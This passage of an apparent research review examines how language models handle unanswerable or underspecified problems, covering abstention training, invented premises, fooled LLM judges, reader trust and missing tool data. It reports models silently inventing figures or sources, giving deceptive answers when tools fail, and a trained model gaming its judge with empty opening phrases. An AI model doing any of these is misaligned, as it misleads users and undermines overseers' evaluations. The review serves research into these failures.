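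Qiu and colleagues, who call this behavior ungrounded reasoning, describe the same sequence in other models. A response often includes a phrase like "we need to know" in its first half, then moves to "let us assume" and carries on. They measure how much text follows the first sign of doubt:

GapRatio = (T_total − T_suspect) / T_total

T_total is the length of the response in tokens, and T_suspect is the position of the first doubt. The second measure, the premise detection rate, is the share of incomplete problems that the model identifies as incomplete.

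They summarize their early results as a GapRatio above 47.7% and a detection rate below 41%. These are close to one model's averages over three of Fan and colleagues' collections. The GapRatio was 63% on the swapped questions, 43% on the formulas and 37% on GSM8K, so the swapped questions were the only collection where more than half of the text came after the first doubt. The detection rates, in the same order, were 49%, 30% and 45%.

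The GapRatio measures wasted text better than it measures fabrication. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, Lani bakes 55 cookies and the question is how many are in each jar, but the number of jars is missing. The model's output soon mentions the missing number. It then tries five jars, which would give 11 cookies each, rejects that because nothing supports the five, repeats itself for a while and finally states that the question lacks information. The GapRatio is high, although the model gave no invented answer. A model that stops promptly can also score badly. If doubt appears at token 10 and the response ends at token 40 with a request for the number, the GapRatio is 75%.

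The detection rate also differs from a measure used by Fan and colleagues, who had GPT-4o check the reasoning for any doubt about whether the problem was solvable. GPT-4o found such doubt in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the shortened GSM8K problems, on average in the second paragraph. However, DeepSeek-R1 abstained on only about one in six of these problems.

### Why noticing doesn't lead to stopping

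These doubts may be weaker evidence than they seem, because reasoning models also second-guess themselves on solvable problems, and Fan and colleagues looked for doubt only in responses to the shortened ones. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 sets of questions, some of which call for abstention. Counting doubts in the reasoning as abstentions produced more false alarms, especially for s1, whose developers trained it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work.

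Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, offer better evidence that models do recognize when information is missing. They tested five open reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 unanswerable problems from Shi and colleagues' collection. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. Some responses did so, some gave an invented answer, and others reached the 10,000-token limit before finishing.

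The researchers then interrupted the failed responses partway through and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the endless responses, the model could then correctly answer "I don't know." Many of the models could also explain what was wrong with the problem, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had asked them why it was unanswerable, which revealed that it was.

Liu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. By the end of the reasoning, most classifiers were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' confidence in "I don't know" was lower during the failed responses than during the successful ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that models often recognize an unanswerable question but lack the confidence to act on it.

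The transcript about Kyle's book suggests that reluctance might come from training. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept returning to what the expected answer was, as a student's might in an exam. If nearly every training problem had an answer, concluding that a problem had none would seldom have been correct.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

Developers often train reasoning models by having them attempt problems, checking the final answers with software, and adjusting the models to make successful responses more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong guess, as it does in benchmarks that count only right answers.

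Shi and colleagues found that four small models all refused less often after this kind of training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% after.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, made it more accurate on answerable questions. It did not get better at abstaining, and on one set it got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

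Training a model to imitate example answers can reduce abstention, as rewarding right answers can. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The final stage, which used checkable answers, reduced abstention, but on questions with missing context, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage, when the model learned by imitating example answers. The researchers suspect that those examples seldom included such questions. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, and it then wrote longer answers to word problems and abstained less.

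*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (August 2026) finds the same harm from answer-only training, which cut Qwen3-8B's score on missing-premise problems from 22.8 to 8.7 and Qwen3-14B's from 29.2 to 5.3. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* that leading models abstained on between 18.6% and 41.4% of questions with missing information, despite doing very well on solvable ones.

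But the harm depends on what the training rewards. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a benefit from rewarding shorter reasoning and prompting the model to stop as soon as it finds that information is missing. Shi and colleagues kept the usual method but replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B then refused 81% of the unanswerable word problems, up from 1% with standard training. Its GSM8K score fell from 90% to 88%, and its score on a harder competition fell from 55% to 47%. A smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

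Shi and colleagues also argue that the caution carries over to other subjects, because Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. However, all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on that set, so the result doesn't show that the model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones outside mathematics.

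### Training a model to ask

A refusal leaves the user without an answer, even if they could easily have supplied the missing number. Qiu and colleagues therefore train models to ask for it, with a method they call GRIL. The model gets up to four turns. If it tries to solve an incomplete problem, it hears that the answer is wrong and can try again. If it points out that information is missing, it receives the deleted sentence and can solve the whole problem. The reward on an incomplete problem is

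R = 0.3 × R_detect + 0.7 × R_solve, with R_detect = r × 0.5ⁿ

Here r is a fixed base reward, n is the number of turns the model used before asking, and R_solve is a fixed reward for a correct final answer. If both fixed rewards are 1, a model that asks immediately and then solves the problem earns 1.00. It earns 0.85 if it makes one wrong attempt before asking, 0.30 if it asks immediately but then answers incorrectly, and nothing if it never asks. Half of the training problems are complete, and the model loses 2 points for an unnecessary request on those, so it can't do well by always asking.

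The penalty for delay counts turns, not tokens, so long reasoning before a question in the first reply doesn't increase it. Even so, Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses became 41% shorter.

Qiu and colleagues compared their method with a prompt warning that information might be missing, and with training on example conversations. These are the results on 865 GSM8K problems with a number removed:

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B: detected | Qwen2.5-1.5B: solved | Qwen2.5-3B: detected | Qwen2.5-3B: solved |
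|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.6% | 1.8% | 28.0% | 20.6% |
| Prompt alone | 45.7% | 21.0% | 81.5% | 54.9% |
| Training on examples | 64.6% | 31.6% | 90.3% | 62.7% |
| GRIL | 90.8% | 61.6% | 88.0% | 73.5% |

For the smaller model, the prompt alone produced nearly half of the total improvement in detection but only a third of the improvement in solving. For the larger model, the prompt produced most of the improvement, and the version trained on examples detected slightly more gaps than the version trained with GRIL. The advantage of reinforcement learning over a simple warning may therefore be even smaller in more capable models.

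One problem asks the model to divide an integer by 3, divide the same integer by 5 and add the two remainders, but doesn't give the integer. Before training, the model added up all the possible remainders and got 15, though they add up to 13. It still answered 15 after being told three times that this was wrong. After training, it replied that it needed the integer. When told that dividing the integer by 15 leaves a remainder of 7, it correctly answered 3.

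Real users are less helpful than this training partner, because it is always right about whether something is missing and can supply the exact sentence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that deleting sentences from school problems covers only a narrow range of missing information.

Gu and colleagues make the decision to stop a separate step. Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, trains a model to begin by writing a verdict on whether the question is answerable. If the verdict is no, the model must stop and say so. They tested it on mathematics, science, history and medical questions:

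| | DeepSeek 14B: noticed | DeepSeek 14B: abstained | Qwen3 30B: noticed | Qwen3 30B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Prompt alone | 56.5% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

After training, both models abstained almost every time they detected a gap. But the Qwen model detected no more gaps than it had with a prompt, and still missed over a quarter of them. The method therefore gets models to abstain when they detect a gap, but some models also need to get better at detecting gaps.

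After training, the DeepSeek model declined 7.6% of solvable questions, and its share of correct answers on them fell from 91.8% to 86.8%. With only the prompt, it got 89.1% right. Compared with the prompt, the training prevented about 36 unsupported answers per 100 unanswerable questions and lost about two correct answers per 100 solvable ones, so it is worthwhile unless unanswerable questions are rare.

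*Ask, Condition or Abstain* rewards a wider range of replies. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, give an example that suits it: a living room is 6 meters long, and the user wants to know how many 60-centimeter tiles to buy, but doesn't give the width. These hypothetical replies would earn the following rewards:

| Reply | Kind | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| How wide is the room? | Request | 1.0 |
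| Ten tiles per row, times the width divided by 0.6 meters, rounded up | Conditional answer | 0.6 |
| It is impossible to say without the width. | Abstention | 0.3 |
| Assuming the room is 4.2 meters wide, 70 tiles | Stated assumption | −0.3 |
| 70 tiles | Silent assumption | −1.0 |

The researchers trained models on problem sets in which up to 30% of the problems had been made incomplete, and compared this method with a simpler one that trained a model only to write "I don't know". On their own test of 274 problems, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 with the new method and 48.7 with the simpler one, while Qwen3-14B scored 57.2 and 49.4 respectively. The new method also reduced performance on ordinary mathematics by less. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 91.5% with the new method, 88.0% with the simpler one and 93.9% with answer-only training.

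The gain over plain refusal is small for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the test favors the new method because it scores replies by the same five categories that the training rewarded. The test also judges a single reply, without supplying the missing number. Qiu and colleagues' test is more demanding here because it credits a model with solving a problem only if the model can use the number it asked for. But their method doesn't reward conditional answers, which would help a user who doesn't know the missing number.

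All these training experiments used small models. Qiu and colleagues' models have at most about 3 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of the experiments, tested by Gu and colleagues, has 30 billion. None is comparable to the leading products of late 2026, which may already have had similar training.

Telling a model that it may ask questions takes much less work than retraining it. Huang and colleagues tried this on five leading reasoning models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7. The models asked for information in about a quarter of cases when given only an incomplete problem, and in about half when the prompt invited questions.

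### Stated and silent assumptions

Assuming a missing value can be reasonable. Engineers and accountants do it constantly, and a customer choosing tiles may prefer a rough number to a question. A model writing an automated report may have nobody to ask. If the model states that it assumed a width of 4.2 meters, the customer can see whether that is right and correct it if necessary.

This is a good defense of stated assumptions but not of silent ones. The customer who reads only "70 tiles" doesn't know that the model chose the width, and may assume that it used a typical room or something from earlier in the conversation. One of the models that Liu and colleagues tested also gave a source for the number it invented. Asked how much a shopper would save by buying an appliance through a television advertisement, it wrote that the advertisement charged $9.99 for shipping and handling, though the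 question mentioned no such charge.

In its answer about Kyle's book, DeepSeek-R1 told the user that it had assumed a 25% discount. It called this a common assumption, although it had found no support for it in more than 30 paragraphs of reasoning. The answer ended with $26 as the original price, and anyone who copies only that last line loses the condition. The original price depends heavily on the discount, and would be $24.38 at 20% and $39 at 50%. The formula 19.50/(1 − d) gives the correct original price for each discount d.

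A model can also state its assumption where the user can't see it, since many products hide the reasoning or show only a summary. If a model writes "let us assume" in its hidden reasoning and then answers with just a number, the user can't tell that it assumed anything.

The scale in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* seems too harsh on some stated assumptions. The answer "If the room is 4.2 meters wide, you need 70 tiles" is nearly conditional and more useful to many customers than a flat refusal, but it might lose points as an assumption. A model could avoid this by giving the formula with one or two worked examples, so that the customer has a number to start from and can see which measurement to take before ordering.

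## False inputs that can be used, and whether judges and readers notice them

A model can finish a calculation that uses a false number, and the calculation looks like any other, whereas a missing number leaves a step the model can't carry out. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested whether models check less when they can use an unsupported fact in a calculation, and whether models that grade finished solutions notice such facts.

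### A useless fact and a usable one

Madiraju, who works at Google, took word problems from GSM8K and attached to each question a fact that appears nowhere in the problem. In one problem, Jones has 14 items and the text doesn't mention money. The question asks for the total in dollars, and the same model answered it in two ways:

| Fact attached to the question | What the model answered |
|---|---|
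| Jones was born in Ohio | The problem has no financial information, so the total cannot be determined |
| Jones sells each item for $3 | 14 × $3 = $42 |

The model identified exactly what was missing when it was given the useless fact, but when it was given the usable one, it used the made-up price without mentioning that the problem gave no prices.

The full experiment varied whether the fact was usable and whether it concerned a person in the problem or someone the problem never mentions. It varied the person because a model might object only to an unfamiliar name. Each of the four combinations had 150 items, and four models responded to all of them. Text-matching rules recorded whether each response flagged the question as unanswerable and whether it gave an answer; a response could do both or neither.

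| Model | Person in the problem? | Flagged, useless fact | Flagged, usable fact | Answered, useless fact | Answered, usable fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | Yes | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | No | 86.7% | 64.0% | 29.3% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 69.3% | 55.3% | 28.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
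| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 90.7% | 79.3% | 18.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Yes | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | No | 92.0% | 84.0% | 23.3% | 38.7% |

When the fact was usable, flagging fell by 8 to 30 points and answering rose by 9 to 37. All 16 differences remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The drop in flagging was smaller for the larger model in each family.

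The models still flagged most of the usable facts, but they often answered anyway. Gemma-4-26B flagged 78.7% of the questions with a usable fact about a person in the problem and answered 48.7% of them. Those figures add up to 127.4%, so it must have done both in at least 27% of its responses.

The scoring rules are a weak point. A hand check of 40 responses found that the rule for detecting answers had missed far more answers when the fact was usable than when it was not. Correcting the rule made the effect larger, but Madiraju accepts that 40 responses are too few to rule out other faults.

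A second test posed the same missing fact either as a question or as a statement. For example, a model asked how many settlements the Normans controlled replies that the passage doesn't give the number, but it answers 4,800 when told that they controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants and asked for the total. On encyclopedia passages, Gemma-4-E2B flagged the missing fact 94.7% of the time when it was posed as a question but only 52.7% of the time when it was posed as a statement. The two Qwen models flagged it at least 94% of the time in both forms, so only one of the three models tested showed the drop on passages. Some responses also falsely attributed the invented figure to the passage, introducing it with "The passage states".

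### When the person asking supplies the fact

Answering $42 may well be right. Someone who writes "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" may be setting a condition, as a teacher does when adapting an exercise. Madiraju cites the philosopher David Lewis, who described how listeners go along with what a speaker takes for granted. For example, if a colleague says that her sister is visiting, listeners accept that she has a sister.

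In the main experiment, the models had no instructions to reject facts that appeared only in the question. Accepting a usable fact also makes the question answerable, but accepting a useless one does not, so a model that simply reasoned from what it was told would flag fewer usable facts than useless ones. The $3 is grounded in the sense used here, because it can be traced to the question, so $42 is not a structural hallucination.

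Madiraju claims only that whether a model checks depends heavily on whether it has something to calculate with. The experiment doesn't show that models fail to check when asked. To find out whether they can, someone would have to repeat the test with an instruction to use only the facts in the problem.

Politeness is a weaker excuse for leaving a statement uncorrected when the model knows it is false. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false statements, first alone and then inside a routine work request. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of them alone and 10.0% inside a request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 99.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus, the most resistant of the eight, from 98.7% to 79.7%. In Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smaller models, internal measurements suggested that the false words were about equally surprising to the model in both settings, so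 it had probably not overlooked the error.

Those figures need some discounting. The work requests discouraged unsolicited comments, so the models were partly following instructions when they left a false statement uncorrected. Chen and colleagues also tried up to ten wordings per statement and appear to have counted a statement as uncorrected if the model failed to correct any one of them. If so, a single request would fail less often than the figures suggest.

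Telling a model to check the question before answering doesn't always help. When Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding, its accuracy on answerable problems fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory problems it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This was one prompt on one small model, and Qiu and colleagues' warning about missing information did help small models. But they had removed numbers from their problems, and a prompt that helps a model notice a missing number may not help it doubt a number that is there.

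### When the model supplies the number itself

The defense from ordinary conversation doesn't cover a total the model made up. The historian never asked the chatbot to suppose that the archive held 412 letters. But Madiraju's main experiment doesn't measure this case, because the question supplied every unsupported fact.

A smaller test comes closer. Madiraju took step-by-step solutions and either deleted an intermediate value or replaced it with a wrong one, then measured how often Gemma-4-E2B still reached the correct answer:

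| Position of the value | Value deleted | Value altered |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.6% | 18.6% |
| Middle | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Late | 97.9% | 34.5% |

A wrong value did more harm than a missing one at every position. Late in a solution, the model could nearly always work around a missing value, but it usually failed when the value was wrong. It flagged the altered value only 34% of the time. This result is harder to explain as cooperation with a request, because nobody had asked the model to assume that value and it could have found the error by checking the original problem.

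Models also seem worse at correcting a statement when it is their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, and let the model continue. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A model that reached the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

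Tsui attributes this to training examples that rarely show anyone correcting themselves. In the usual collections, the median example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median examples contain 30 and 170 such words. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

However, planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. When Tsui showed models errors they had made and left uncorrected, but attributed those errors to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. "Wait" can prompt a model to redo a sum, but it doesn't supply the number of letters in the archive. At most, it could make the chatbot withdraw its figure of 412.

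These tests suggest what happens after a model writes an invented total. Before the model writes "of the 412 letters", the missing denominator might lead it to reply that it has no catalogue. Once it has written the total, every later step has the number it needs, and the model is least likely to check a number in its own text. No one has tested this sequence directly with totals.

Models supply their own premises in advanced work too. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight AI-written proofs. Each depended on at least one claim that the model called a standard argument or a fundamental result without justifying it, a fault they call "premise smuggling". They confirmed no invented citations, so a program that checked references would have found nothing wrong. Such a program would also miss an invented total,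 which usually comes without a reference. Their own tool for auditing premises raised five confirmed flags, all of them genuine, but it missed the problem entirely in half of the proofs. Eight proofs are too few to estimate how common the fault is.

### Models as judges

Researchers and companies often have one model grade another's work. Madiraju gave the same four models worked solutions and asked whether the answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required step, and some contained an invented supporting fact. These are the shares that each judge rejected:

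| Judge | Intact | Step missing | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The three smaller judges treated invented facts and missing steps alike, and the largest was much stricter about invented facts. Madiraju had wrongly predicted that judges would be more lenient toward invented facts than toward missing steps, as the models had been when answering questions. Qwen2.5-3B approved nearly everything, so its results are almost uninformative.

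The judges may have been right to pass some solutions with a missing step, since a reader can often infer the step from the rest. Passing invented facts is harder to excuse, and Gemma-4-26B still passed about 71% of them. Madiraju explains its relative success by saying that an added claim can look out of place, while a judge must reconstruct the whole solution to notice a missing step. If so, an invented total is probably harder to catch than these added facts, because a fraction needs a denominator and the total appears where a reader expects one.

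Some judges go wrong even with the correct answer in front of them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave grading models a question, the correct answer and a response that contained no answer at all, only punctuation or a phrase announcing a solution. They used ten such responses on five sets of questions:

| Judge | Accepted on average | Accepted in the worst case |
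|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

When GPT-4o judged answers to GSM8K problems, the non-answer it wrongly accepted most often was an opening phrase promising a step-by-step solution. It also accepted a single blank space on 36% of the same problems, so the look of reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues discovered the flaw when a model they were training collapsed into writing little more than opening phrases of this kind, because its judge kept rewarding them.

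Among the Qwen judges, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters graded well and had fairly few false acceptances, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models had more. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. Retraining smaller judges on 20,000 answer openings with no content, marked as wrong, brought their rates close to zero on most datasets. Neither remedy would catch the invented count "57 of 300 letters", because its percentage matches the correct answer.

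Judges can also favor a wrong answer because of the words around it. In *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), 17 models chose between two answers, with a cue such as "let me think" inserted just before the wrong one. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% on the most vulnerable sets, which asked about human preferences, and by 2% to 9% on factual questions. GPT-5 was among the most resistant models.

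A brief statement endorsing the wrong answer lowered judges' accuracy more than longer fake reasoning, such as a fabricated chain of steps or feigned second thoughts. Prompts that told judges to ignore such cues or to reconsider raised accuracy by up to 10% on factual questions. On preference questions they did little, and asking reasoning models to reflect sometimes lowered their accuracy by 8%.

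### Readers and worked explanations

People do respond to the length of an explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans read answers from language models and estimated how likely each was to be right. The researchers varied the explanations shown to 179 of the participants. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for the long versions and 24 to 34 for the short ones. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the model's confidence.

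Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people told them apart as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. These models are now old, but the finding is about how people read.

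Explanations that began "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, and people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's internal probability. The equivalent for a total would be "about 400 letters, which is a guess".

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Its replies came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. This is how people responded when the chatbot was wrong:

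| Reply contained | Agreed with the wrong answer | Wanted to ask a follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Links | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and links | 76.9% | 25.6% |

Agreement was high throughout because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. An explanation raised agreement by less than five points but more than halved the share of people who wanted to ask anything further. Similarly, Madiraju found that models objected less when they had an input they could use.

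A smaller experiment gives less support to the idea that reasoning misleads people. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with four right answers and four wrong ones. Each type of explanation had 25 participants:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
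|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. In their figures, however, full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which they call false trust, was highest among people who saw no explanation. Each percentage for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could be chance. The apparent benefit of giving arguments for and against an answer could also be chance, although the idea is sensible. For example, an argument against the answer 15.3% might start with the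 question of where the 412 came from.

When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers correct, but only 55.8% of their judgments were right.

### Why clean working hides an invented total

A reader who has only the text can check the division, the units and whether the conclusion follows. The chatbot's 63 of 412 passes all three checks because they only compare parts of the calculation with one another, and everything after the total was calculated from it.

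Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the point more exact. The odds that a total is grounded, after someone sees clean working, are

odds before × P(clean working | grounded total) / P(clean working | invented total)

If a model divides correctly 99% of the time whether or not it made up the total, correct division is no evidence either way about whether the total is real. With people, careful working probably is some evidence, since someone who sets out a calculation carefully has usually taken care to look up the numbers. If careful working were twice as common with real totals as with invented ones, seeing it would raise the odds that a total is real from even to two to one. Readers may trust careful working from chatbots because doing so serves them reasonably well with colleagues.

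Readers can still notice an invented total if it conflicts with something else in the text. Three of the 12 wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves, and people agreed with those 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Those figures put Brazil's share at just under half, and several participants noticed the discrepancy.

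If the chatbot had instead made up a continental population of 300 million, Brazil's share would have been 71%, and the explanation would have supported its conclusion. The total would have been less accurate, but the answer would have been more convincing. A model that works backwards from a conclusion, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the cosine, would tend to produce this kind of total.

When the calculation is sound, a reader needs a fact from outside the text to catch a false input. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people solved problems aloud with ChatGPT. In one problem, Sue puts a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubles the amount on each square after that. If the board has n squares, the last one holds 2ⁿ⁻¹ grains, so counting ten squares too few makes the answer 1,024 times too small. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, which rechecking the doubling would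 not have revealed. One participant accepted its answer at first and found the mistake only after checking sources.

In the larger experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, even though half of their questions came with links. When the chatbot was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of that gap may be due to differences between people who choose to click and those who don't. Even those who opened a link usually answered incorrectly, perhaps because they had a whole page to read and no indication of which fact to check. Linking the total to the line that contains it would give readers only one number to compare.

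## Missing files and failed tool calls

A link to the source doesn't help if the source never reached the model, for example because an upload failed or a database query timed out. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied GPT-5, describes a test of this situation in which OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from research papers. OpenAI's older reasoning model o3 still answered 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

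### Training models to admit that data is missing

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit when it couldn't complete a task by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for saying so. For some tasks the company deleted important content from the user's request, and for others it disabled the web browser or made it return error codes. In a test with a broken browser, o3 gave a deceptive response 61% of the time and GPT-5 11%.

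These tests closely resemble the training, so they may exaggerate how much the model learned about missing information in general. On AbstentionBench, whose questions are more varied, GPT-5 abstained in 53% of the cases that called for it, compared with 44% for o3. That nine-point improvement is much smaller than the 78-point improvement on missing images.

The improvement on missing images didn't last either. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave these rates of answering without the image for the next two models:

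| Output rules in the prompt | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 put strict rules, such as "Only output an integer", ahead of abstaining, and that this partly explained the increase. Strict rules can't explain all of it, since GPT-5.2 also answered more often than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules. Nor do they force a model to answer, since they made no difference to GPT-5.1.

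The strict condition is more relevant for counts. Someone who wants to put a model's answers into a spreadsheet will probably ask for a bare number, which leaves the model no room to mention that the file is missing. The prompt should offer an alternative, such as the word "missing", as in Usman's experiments with forms.

The same model, GPT-5.2, refused two thirds of the Oolong questions at 256,000 tokens. The two tests differ in too many ways for a close comparison, but a model's willingness to abstain in one setting is a poor guide to what it will do in another.

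Rates in ordinary use are much lower, presumably because most users do attach their files. Software that monitored GPT-5.2's reasoning on a large sample of real conversations flagged 1.6% of the conversations for deception of any kind, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1.

Newer models do better on comparable tests, though not on every related measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test where the task would normally need a web search but the search tool is unavailable. A model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in conversations about health, GPT-5.4 asked for context much less than GPT-5.2 and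 was weaker when information might be missing.

A tenfold ratio could mean a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%, so it is little help in judging how reliable the new model is. The test also measures whether a model discloses that a tool is missing, not whether it invents results. A model that answers correctly from memory but doesn't mention the missing search tool fails, just like one that makes up search results.

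Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers missing tools and missing files, with 500 prompts for each. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on that document, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 84.8% of the prompts that needed a tool it didn't have, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models sometimes wrote fake tool results. On prompts with a missing attachment or other missing context, Mythos Preview scored 93.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 later scored 89.5% on the missing-tool prompts and 91.8% on the missing-context prompts.

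### When the tool reports success

A search tool that is switched off is fairly easy to notice, but a tool can also run, report success and return nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested this with 1,024 requests for exact values from fictional company systems, such as an account balance or a product's stock level. The model had to call a tool, which returned something unusable on every attempt.

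The requests cover eight kinds of failure. Two come with an error status, and the other six come with the status "ok". The main analysis uses the 688 requests for values that the tool was supposed to provide, 86 for each kind of failure. These are the shares of dishonest responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| What the tool returned | Status | Plain prompt | Prompt to rely on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
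| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters | ok | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | ok | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Data without the field needed | ok | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Nothing | ok | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The second prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, as a company's own instructions might. With that prompt, the average was 18.8% across the six silent failures and zero across the two that came with an error status. With the plain prompt, the averages were 13.2% and 1.2%.

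Sethi and colleagues count a response as dishonest if it gives a value that the tool's output can't support, or if it refuses for a false reason, such as claiming that the model has no access to account balances. Under the second prompt, 97 of the 688 responses were dishonest, and 96 of those gave an unsupported value.

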